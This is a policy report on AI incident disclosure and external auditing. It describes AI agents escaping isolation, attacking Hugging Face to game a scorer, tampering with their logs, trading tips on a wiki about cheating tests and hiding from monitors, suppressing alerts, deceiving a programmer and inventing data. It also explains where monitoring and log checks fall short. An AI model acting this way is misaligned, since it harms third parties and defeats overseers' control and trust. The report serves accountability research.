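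California's SB 53 combines features from both columns. Like a system for accountability, it requires companies to report and mostly covers severe harm. But the reports go to an emergency agency, which may pass them on to an attorney general who can sue. Companies therefore have some reason to fear reporting, while the state hears about few of the near misses it could learn from. That is a large loss if AI resembles medicine, since Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1 percent caused major harm.

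### Pilots, railways and self-driving cars

The best-known system for learning from incidents is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff can report their own mistakes. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. The space agency NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes details that would identify the reporter, and the FAA mostly cannot use the reports to punish anyone. According to Wei and Heim, the system has turned up safety information that no other source provided.

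The same design failed on the railways, where the regulator also had NASA run the programme. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that a programme for AI might fail in the same way. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost none.

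In automated driving, a legal duty to report brought to light crashes that nobody outside the companies had been able to count before. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been active shortly before impact. The agency's first figures, published a year later, included 392 crashes involving driver assistance, of which Teslas accounted for 273.

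The count was hard to interpret, though, because a company with better monitoring could look more dangerous. Teslas transmit crash data to the company, while some other manufacturers hear about a crash only if a customer complains. The order also let companies mark the written account of a crash as confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the system was operating where its designers intended. Tesla did this routinely. The agency could read the accounts, but the public could see only that a crash had happened, not how. When the agency revised the order in June 2025, it gave companies more time to report and still let them withhold the account from the public.

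Companies also exploit vague or narrow duties. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that were supposed to give the same agency documents about safety defects. The carmakers answered in confusing language and denied that the problems concerned safety, but one later recalled cars for those same problems. Some states' data breach laws exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

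### The July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know which model was responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert at OpenAI set off an investigation on 19 July, and the next day staff found evidence that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. The company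 disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI deserves some credit for coming forward within a day of making the connection, when Hugging Face still could not name the culprit. But it had missed earlier chances to find out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had already raised an alarm, and responders had traced the activity to agents moving through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

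These weeks illustrate a difficulty for any reporting deadline. The 15 days in California's law start when a developer discovers an incident, but in a large company one team may know in May what its managers understand only in July. Even under New York's stricter test of reasonable belief, a court would have to decide whose belief counts.

### What OpenAI published, and what it left out

OpenAI faced demands for details almost immediately. Its president, Greg Brockman, would not answer journalists' questions during the investigation, but the company promised a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI staff revealed at a security conference on 5 August that the behaviour had begun in May. The company published a 37-page account on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis the same day.

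The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had described the agents as trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI also reported that most agents already had the answers, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

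The Failure Transparency principle is about being able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Hugging Face could study its own servers to see what the attackers had done, but the best evidence of why they did it was in transcripts that only OpenAI had. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 of these, including the agents' written reasoning, and METR called this "an excellent precedent". But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably show why it acts as it does, so even full access might not have explained the agents' behavior.

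OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. The investigators could examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, and they had a few days in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who thought these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible.

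### The wiki incident and the lawsuit

On 4 September the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, published evidence of an earlier case. For about two months in the spring, AI agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup.

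Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the July attack. Unnamed employees told the agency that executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It confirmed the incident the day after the Reuters story and conceded that such events called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company also argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for when to report such incidents.

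On 9 September, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 other websites (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI published six more incidents, the first under a new voluntary disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). It also introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

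California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the case singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" faces.

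If the figures are right, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents. The figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and no court has tested them. "Lost control" could also cover anything from a serious break-in to an agent that briefly visited a forbidden website.

After the July attack, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and OpenAI refused to answer. Bonta's office had the power to demand answers, and it got the state's number through a subpoena served on 30 September. An authority with that power can learn about events that no reporting law covers, but it first needs a reason to suspect something. In this case, Hugging Face's announcement and the researchers' report had given it plenty.

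### Why the law missed these incidents

In *Deviant Machines*, Georgetown University researchers Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) studied 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules, most of them at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some were much smaller than the July attack. In one, an OpenAI model could not get county earnings data, so it invented nine figures and claimed to have copied them from a chart. The researchers think nearly all the incidents fall outside SB 53's duty to report, but leave the final answer to a separate legal analysis.

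In the July attack, for example, OpenAI lost control of its agents, but under SB 53 that counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The damage was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The best argument that OpenAI had a duty to report the attack relies on the law's fourth category, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions. The law makes an exception for tests of deception, but it might not apply here because the test was designed to measure hacking. The state would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer.

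Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki incident either. The European Commission, however, confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki. The Commission would not say when, so the report may have arrived only after the journalists started asking. Even if the report came earlier, the wiki's users and the American public learned nothing from it.

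A wider definition would still not reach incidents that companies fail to notice. Criminologists call crimes that never enter the records the "dark figure", and Lemieux and Abouzeid give several signs of one in AI:

- In the training runs behind two of the incidents OpenAI disclosed, its monitors covered only 20 percent of samples.
- Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of four cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests.
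- Transluce, an independent laboratory, used public records to move the earliest known activity of this kind from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025.
- OpenAI has said that reviewing its logs will take months, and has been notifying dozens of outside organisations.

If a monitor checks a random 20 percent of samples and detects all the misbehaviour in them, misbehaviour that occurs in one sample has an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed, but misbehaviour that occurs in ten samples has only an 11 percent chance of going entirely unnoticed. Partial monitoring is therefore fairly good at finding repeated misbehaviour but poor at finding a single serious event. Real monitors miss more than this example suggests, because they also overlook some misbehaviour in the samples they check.

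None of this shows how common such incidents are, because the 18 cases are only those that somebody noticed and made public, and the researchers rarely knew how many runs had gone well. The exception was a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, after deliberately switching on internet access and switching off some safeguards. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused. Lemieux and Abouzeid want reporting systems to count such contained cases too. Otherwise officials cannot tell whether a rise in reports means worse models, better monitoring or more testing.

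### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must already describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can face legal liability if they mislead investors. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether this duty makes AI harms public. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. AI models sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had disclosed that type of risk at either time.

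| Category | Disclosed before the incident | Disclosed after it | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents at Google's parent company, Alphabet, show the difference between covered and missed incidents. In November 2024 the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's filings warned about that type of risk before and afterwards, so the incident counts as covered. In the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. No filing mentioned that type of risk, so it counts as missed.

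The filings disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think the reason is financial. A faulty product can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, but damage to public debate rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. The pattern was much the same within individual companies, so differences between firms do not explain it.

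Calling an incident "covered" means little, because it means only that the company had warned that something of this kind could happen, not that it reported the incident. In 746 of the 845 covered cases, the company's next filing left the warning unchanged or altered it without adding anything about that type of risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. The share of missed incidents fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, but mostly because companies began to list more AI risks after ChatGPT appeared.

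The study's databases depend on press coverage, so they leave out incidents that nobody has exposed. The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. A company that fails to disclose an incident does not necessarily break the law, because a harm can be serious for its victims but immaterial to investors.

### Employees as a source

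Someone inside the company usually knows about an incident before any regulator does. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risks without retaliation.

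In their letter, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed to a weakness in ordinary whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal acts. They explained that California's general law already protected employees who reported violations to the government or inside their company. But many dangerous things an AI company could do break no law, so they wanted to protect anyone who reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger to the public. They opposed limiting this protection to cases where a company had violated its own policies, because the company with the weakest policies would then have the least to fear from its staff.

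SB 53 adopted part of this. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes contractors, as well as an engineer on another team who sees something alarming in the logs.

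The act doesn't protect disclosures to the press, such as those the employees made to Reuters about the wiki. European law protects some public disclosures when other channels have failed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, written before SB 53 passed, criticised Californian proposals for omitting such protection. It also objected that the maximum penalty for retaliation under the existing law was only $10,000 per employee for each violation, when many staff at leading AI companies earn several hundred thousand dollars a year.

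A legal right to report is not much use if nobody trusts the recipient. In early results from the Initiative's survey of AI company insiders, very few respondents trusted the government to act quickly and knowledgeably on a report. The Initiative gave no figures, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually worried about retaliation. One respondent said they would not have approached a regulator without knowing whom to contact. Bullock and Arnold proposed a secure government hotline for this reason, and argued that it would also benefit companies, because staff could report a danger without exposing trade secrets to competitors.

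### Whether penalties make companies more candid

A penalty can encourage a company to disclose or hide an incident, depending on what the penalty punishes. Suppose a company has had an incident that outsiders have not noticed. Disclosing it would cost $10 million in lost business and legal fees, while hiding it would cost $30 million if somebody found out. A company that cares only about money will disclose if it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in three.

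If the state also fines the company $20 million for the incident, whether the company discloses it or is exposed, disclosure costs $30 million and exposure costs $50 million. The company will then keep quiet unless the chance of exposure is above 60 percent. If the state instead imposes the fine only for concealment, disclosure costs $10 million and exposure still costs $50 million, so the company will disclose at any chance of exposure above 20 percent.

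A fine for the incident is also meant to make companies prevent incidents. There is some evidence that reporting to an authority that can punish has this effect. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent. The drop suggests that the duty made companies more careful, though it does not show that they reported every breach.

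Bonta's lawsuit could encourage other companies to publish less or to publish more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that publishing less is safer. But the complaint also makes an issue of the gap between the 80 incidents and the 27, so the same lawyer could conclude that a partial account is more dangerous than a full one.

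The civil penalties alone would give a company little reason to report incidents. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court treated each of roughly 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the total would be about $265,000. The court could count violations differently, though, and Bonta's demands that OpenAI surrender profits and change how it tests models could cost the company far more.

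So far, the chance of exposure seems to have influenced OpenAI more than any fine. The company confirmed the wiki incident a day after journalists reported it, and its voluntary framework followed within two weeks. Outsiders could expose the incident because the agents had left their messages on a public website. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders would not have had this evidence.

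## Whether auditors can inspect a system without leaking its secrets

Outsiders need an AI company's permission to see what happens inside its network, and some companies have begun to grant it. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors would work inside their offices, and six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Giving auditors more access lets them establish more, but it also increases the amount of secret information they could leak.

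### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. At the time, auditors of leading models usually had only black-box access, meaning they could send questions and read the answers, as customers do. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. An auditor with black-box access can disprove the claim with one successful request, but cannot prove it. If the model refuses 1,000 requests drawn at random from a large collection, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it would comply with fewer than 0.3 percent of the collection. An attacker's chance of success could be higher, because attackers don't draw requests at random but keep rewording them until one works.

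Some companies show auditors part of a model's internals, such as its chain of thought or the probability it gave to each possible next word. The probabilities can show that the model nearly complied with a request it refused. The chain of thought may show that the model recognised the request as a test, in which case its refusal is weaker evidence of how it would respond to a real user.

An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the full weights, can use a program to search for a version of a request that gets past the refusal, instead of guessing at wordings. The program calculates how small changes to the request would affect the answer. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether it stops refusing. If a small amount of training is enough, a thief who stole the weights could do the same. Casper and colleagues point out that the auditor doesn't need a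 copy of the weights, because the company can keep them and run the auditor's programs on them.

Auditors need access to a company's documents and staff, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, to find out things that even the full weights can't show, such as a manager's decision to skip a test. Training data, code, incident records and interviews can establish what the company knew and when, whether its monitors covered every model in use, and whether the model it tested is the one it released. Failure Transparency often depends on such facts. For example, querying a model would not have recovered OpenAI's transcripts of the July break-in.

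The timing of an audit also matters. Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release, but the July attack happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that testing the final version could not have caught the attack. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and that these risks depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. It wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo now does this kind of work, so it has an interest in recommending it, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

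In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) consider publication insufficient by itself, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose four levels of assurance to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A scale like this would discourage a company from advertising a week of queries as a full inspection.

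### Testers with no special access

Black-box testers see only what a customer could see, so the company has no trade secrets to protect from them, and thousands of people can take part. Their main problems are that testing may break a company's terms of service and that they often don't know whom to tell when they find something.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes remedies borrowed from software security. Testers would follow agreed rules and describe each flaw on a standard form. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and give good-faith testers a safe harbour. A shared system would pass each report to every developer it concerns.

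These measures place little burden on companies, which seem to have no good commercial reason to refuse them. But a tester who has only the public product cannot examine unreleased models that a company uses internally.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic says it wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators will therefore get deep access and share their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic says they need expertise and independence, so they should hold no equity in the company.

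Six people from METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the July attack, are the first to get this access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given them company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

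METR was already most of the way through a study inside Anthropic when the company announced the new access. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff reviewed benchmark results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, although estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed.

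METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a week after the work ended, so Anthropic does not seem to have delayed it for long. But the company could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could have used the confidential details to move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

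METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was comfortably below a limit that it was in fact very close to. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

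An inspector can also check whether redactions are justified. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it read the full text and judged that the company's stated reasons justified the redactions on balance. The public could not have made that judgement without seeing the redacted text.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI used to require outside assessors to get its written approval before publishing their research, according to sample contract terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The terms also treated the assessors' own work, and the contract itself, as OpenAI's confidential information, so an assessor might not have been able to tell readers why a result was missing.

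In September 2026, after the July attack and a similar pledge by Anthropic, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilot projects with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developer's controls, whether models have tried to do so in tests or internal use, and whether the company's monitoring would detect it.
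- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of those monitors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, assessing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is scored.
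- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail and says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about such models. Those results will go in the full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

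This restriction matters because Apollo's argument for embedded evaluators was largely about unreleased models. Transluce will report on those models confidentially, to a body connected to OpenAI. The public will learn only about models it could already test from the outside, though those tests would be much less thorough.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish something it learned in a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential.

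Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale group of researchers, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This makes Apollo a poor choice for an engineer who wants to raise a concern discreetly. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

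| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessment, with nearly the access of the company's own risk team | A fixed subject for each assessor |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the 11-week study | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, devices and workspace |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, narrowly under the October terms | OpenAI, for confidential information |
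| Who may delay publication | Anthropic has no veto; the November study appeared a week after the work ended | OpenAI may ask for a delay |
| Results | The November study and several reviews of risk reports | Apollo has promised two reports and Transluce one |

In principles it issued in September, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is reasonable for a flaw an attacker could exploit, as in coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but much less so for a finding about how the company makes decisions, which nobody outside could use to attack it.

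### Auditors by the end of the year

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, gives these arrangements some political backing. Anthropic describes one commitment as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before those standards are ready.

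Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the July attack, sees a similar problem throughout the field. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an auditor who certifies that a company manages this risk well is mostly giving an opinion. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could join the debate, and readers could tell a demanding evaluator from a lenient one.

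The redactions in METR's November study are a serious obstacle to this plan. Anthropic thought the evidence that would let readers judge METR's reasoning would also help a rival. When evidence would do both, the public can know only that a competent person looked and reached a conclusion, so it matters a good deal who chose that person and what they were allowed to say.

California has passed two laws about who may inspect AI systems. SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, creates a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, which review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

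Both laws will take time to have an effect. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* requires officials to publish the requirements for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and sets a second deadline of 1 December 2027, apparently for the registry of auditors. Companies that meet the Accord's deadline will therefore choose their auditors before California has certified or registered any, and audits under the Illinois law start even later.

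The two laws mainly address the supply of trustworthy auditors. Governor Newsom's November recommendations would create demand for them by requiring independent testing and verification throughout a model's training and use. The September order had asked officials to consider requiring large developers to keep verification organisations permanently on site. If a company claimed this was a taking of its property, the state could rely on the Supreme Court's general exemption for health and safety inspections.

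### Looking without taking anything away

A long-established way to protect secrets during an inspection is to have the auditor read documents in a locked room on the company's premises, on a computer without an internet connection. The company checks the auditor's notes before the auditor leaves with them. Courts use a similar arrangement for source code under protective orders. The arrangement works well for documents but slows down any test that needs a lot of computing power or the auditor's own software.

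Remote queries let auditors work from their own offices. With ordinary queries, the company sends back only the model's answers. For deeper tests, the auditor can send a program, which the company runs on the weights before returning the results. A dishonest auditor could try to smuggle the weights out in those results, but the company can prevent this by limiting how much data it returns. At 10 megabytes a day, copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take more than 270 years.

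A limit like this does not protect an idea, because an auditor can remember it. In the earlier example, the sentence that identified the right training recipe would have saved a rival $90 million. Model weights are therefore easier to protect from an auditor than training methods, even though the weights are more valuable to a thief. Methods need different protections, such as confidentiality agreements and rules about where an auditor may work next. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols.

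Protected hardware can reduce how much the two sides have to trust each other. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor then signs a statement of which program it ran. The company can load its model and the auditor can load the test questions, and both see only the score, not each other's material. The questions need to stay secret because a company that knew them could train its model to pass, a concern central to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. However, researchers with physical access to such machines have broken into the sealed memory, and the company being audited usually owns the machine. The two sides could keep it in a third party's building instead.

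### Checking 10,000 log entries

An auditor who arrives after an accident needs to know that the company has not rewritten its records in the meantime. A cryptographic commitment can help. It relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find another file with the same hash.

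Suppose a company has a log of 10,000 entries about what its AI agents did:

1. The company adds a random string to each entry, so that nobody can guess a short entry and test the guess. It calculates a hash for each, then combines the hashes in pairs, and those results in pairs again, until one hash remains.
2. It gives this last hash to the auditor, who learns nothing from it about the contents of the log.
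3. Months later, the auditor picks 150 entries at random and asks to see them.
4. For each one, the company shows the entry, its random string and up to 14 other hashes. The auditor uses these to recalculate the last hash and compares it with the one received at the start.

Suppose a company has altered 200 entries in a log of 10,000, or 2 percent, and an auditor checks 150 entries chosen at random. Each has a 98 percent chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all 150 are unaltered is about 0.98^150, or 5 percent. The auditor therefore has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered entry while seeing only 1.5 percent of the log. If the company kept the original entries, it can still pass the check by showing them, but the auditor then reads what the company wanted to hide.

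A company hiding a single embarrassing event would alter far fewer entries. The auditor's chance of picking an altered entry would fall to about 26 percent if the company changed 20 entries, and to 1.5 percent if it changed one. Random checks are therefore good at exposing widespread tampering but likely to miss a single rewritten entry. After a known accident, the auditor should ask for every entry from the hours around it. Protected hardware could also compare all 10,000 entries with the original hash and report only whether they match, but nobody would read the entries as part of that check.

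No check of this kind can find an event that the company never logged, so a commitment would not have filled the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, for example. Nor can it detect an entry that was false from the start. If an agent tampers with its own records, as some did in the July attack, before the company calculates the hash, the false version will pass every later check. Companies can leave less time for tampering by committing to their logs every few minutes. Auditors can also compare the logs with records that the company does not control, such as those of a website its agents visited.

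The same method works for a model's weights. A company that commits to the weights on the day it sells a system can later prove that an expert is testing the version it sold.

### Leaks, dependence and too few people

Companies can fairly object that every auditor is another target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, somebody probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Such theft is much harder when auditors work in a locked room or on the company's own hardware, because the auditor's computers never hold the secret. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a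 careless remark could also reveal one company's methods to its rival. METR could reduce this risk by sending different people to each company.

A more basic objection is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to step aside.

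Refusing payment only partly solves this problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no money for risk assessments, but companies give it free use of their models and the access it cannot do without. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to internal models, acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with companies affected some of its judgement calls. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no, and he thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work.

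METR's record is better than Gyges's argument suggests. In May 2026, a review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and METR expected the company to revise its public report. In November, METR published the finding about the early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR more access between the two, so METR has not yet lost its place by criticizing the company. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. If Anthropic ended the arrangement tomorrow, METR could do little except complain. The law gives bank examiners the right to inspect a bank, so the bank cannot send them home. An AI auditor would need a similar right before it could publish a seriously damaging finding without risking its access.

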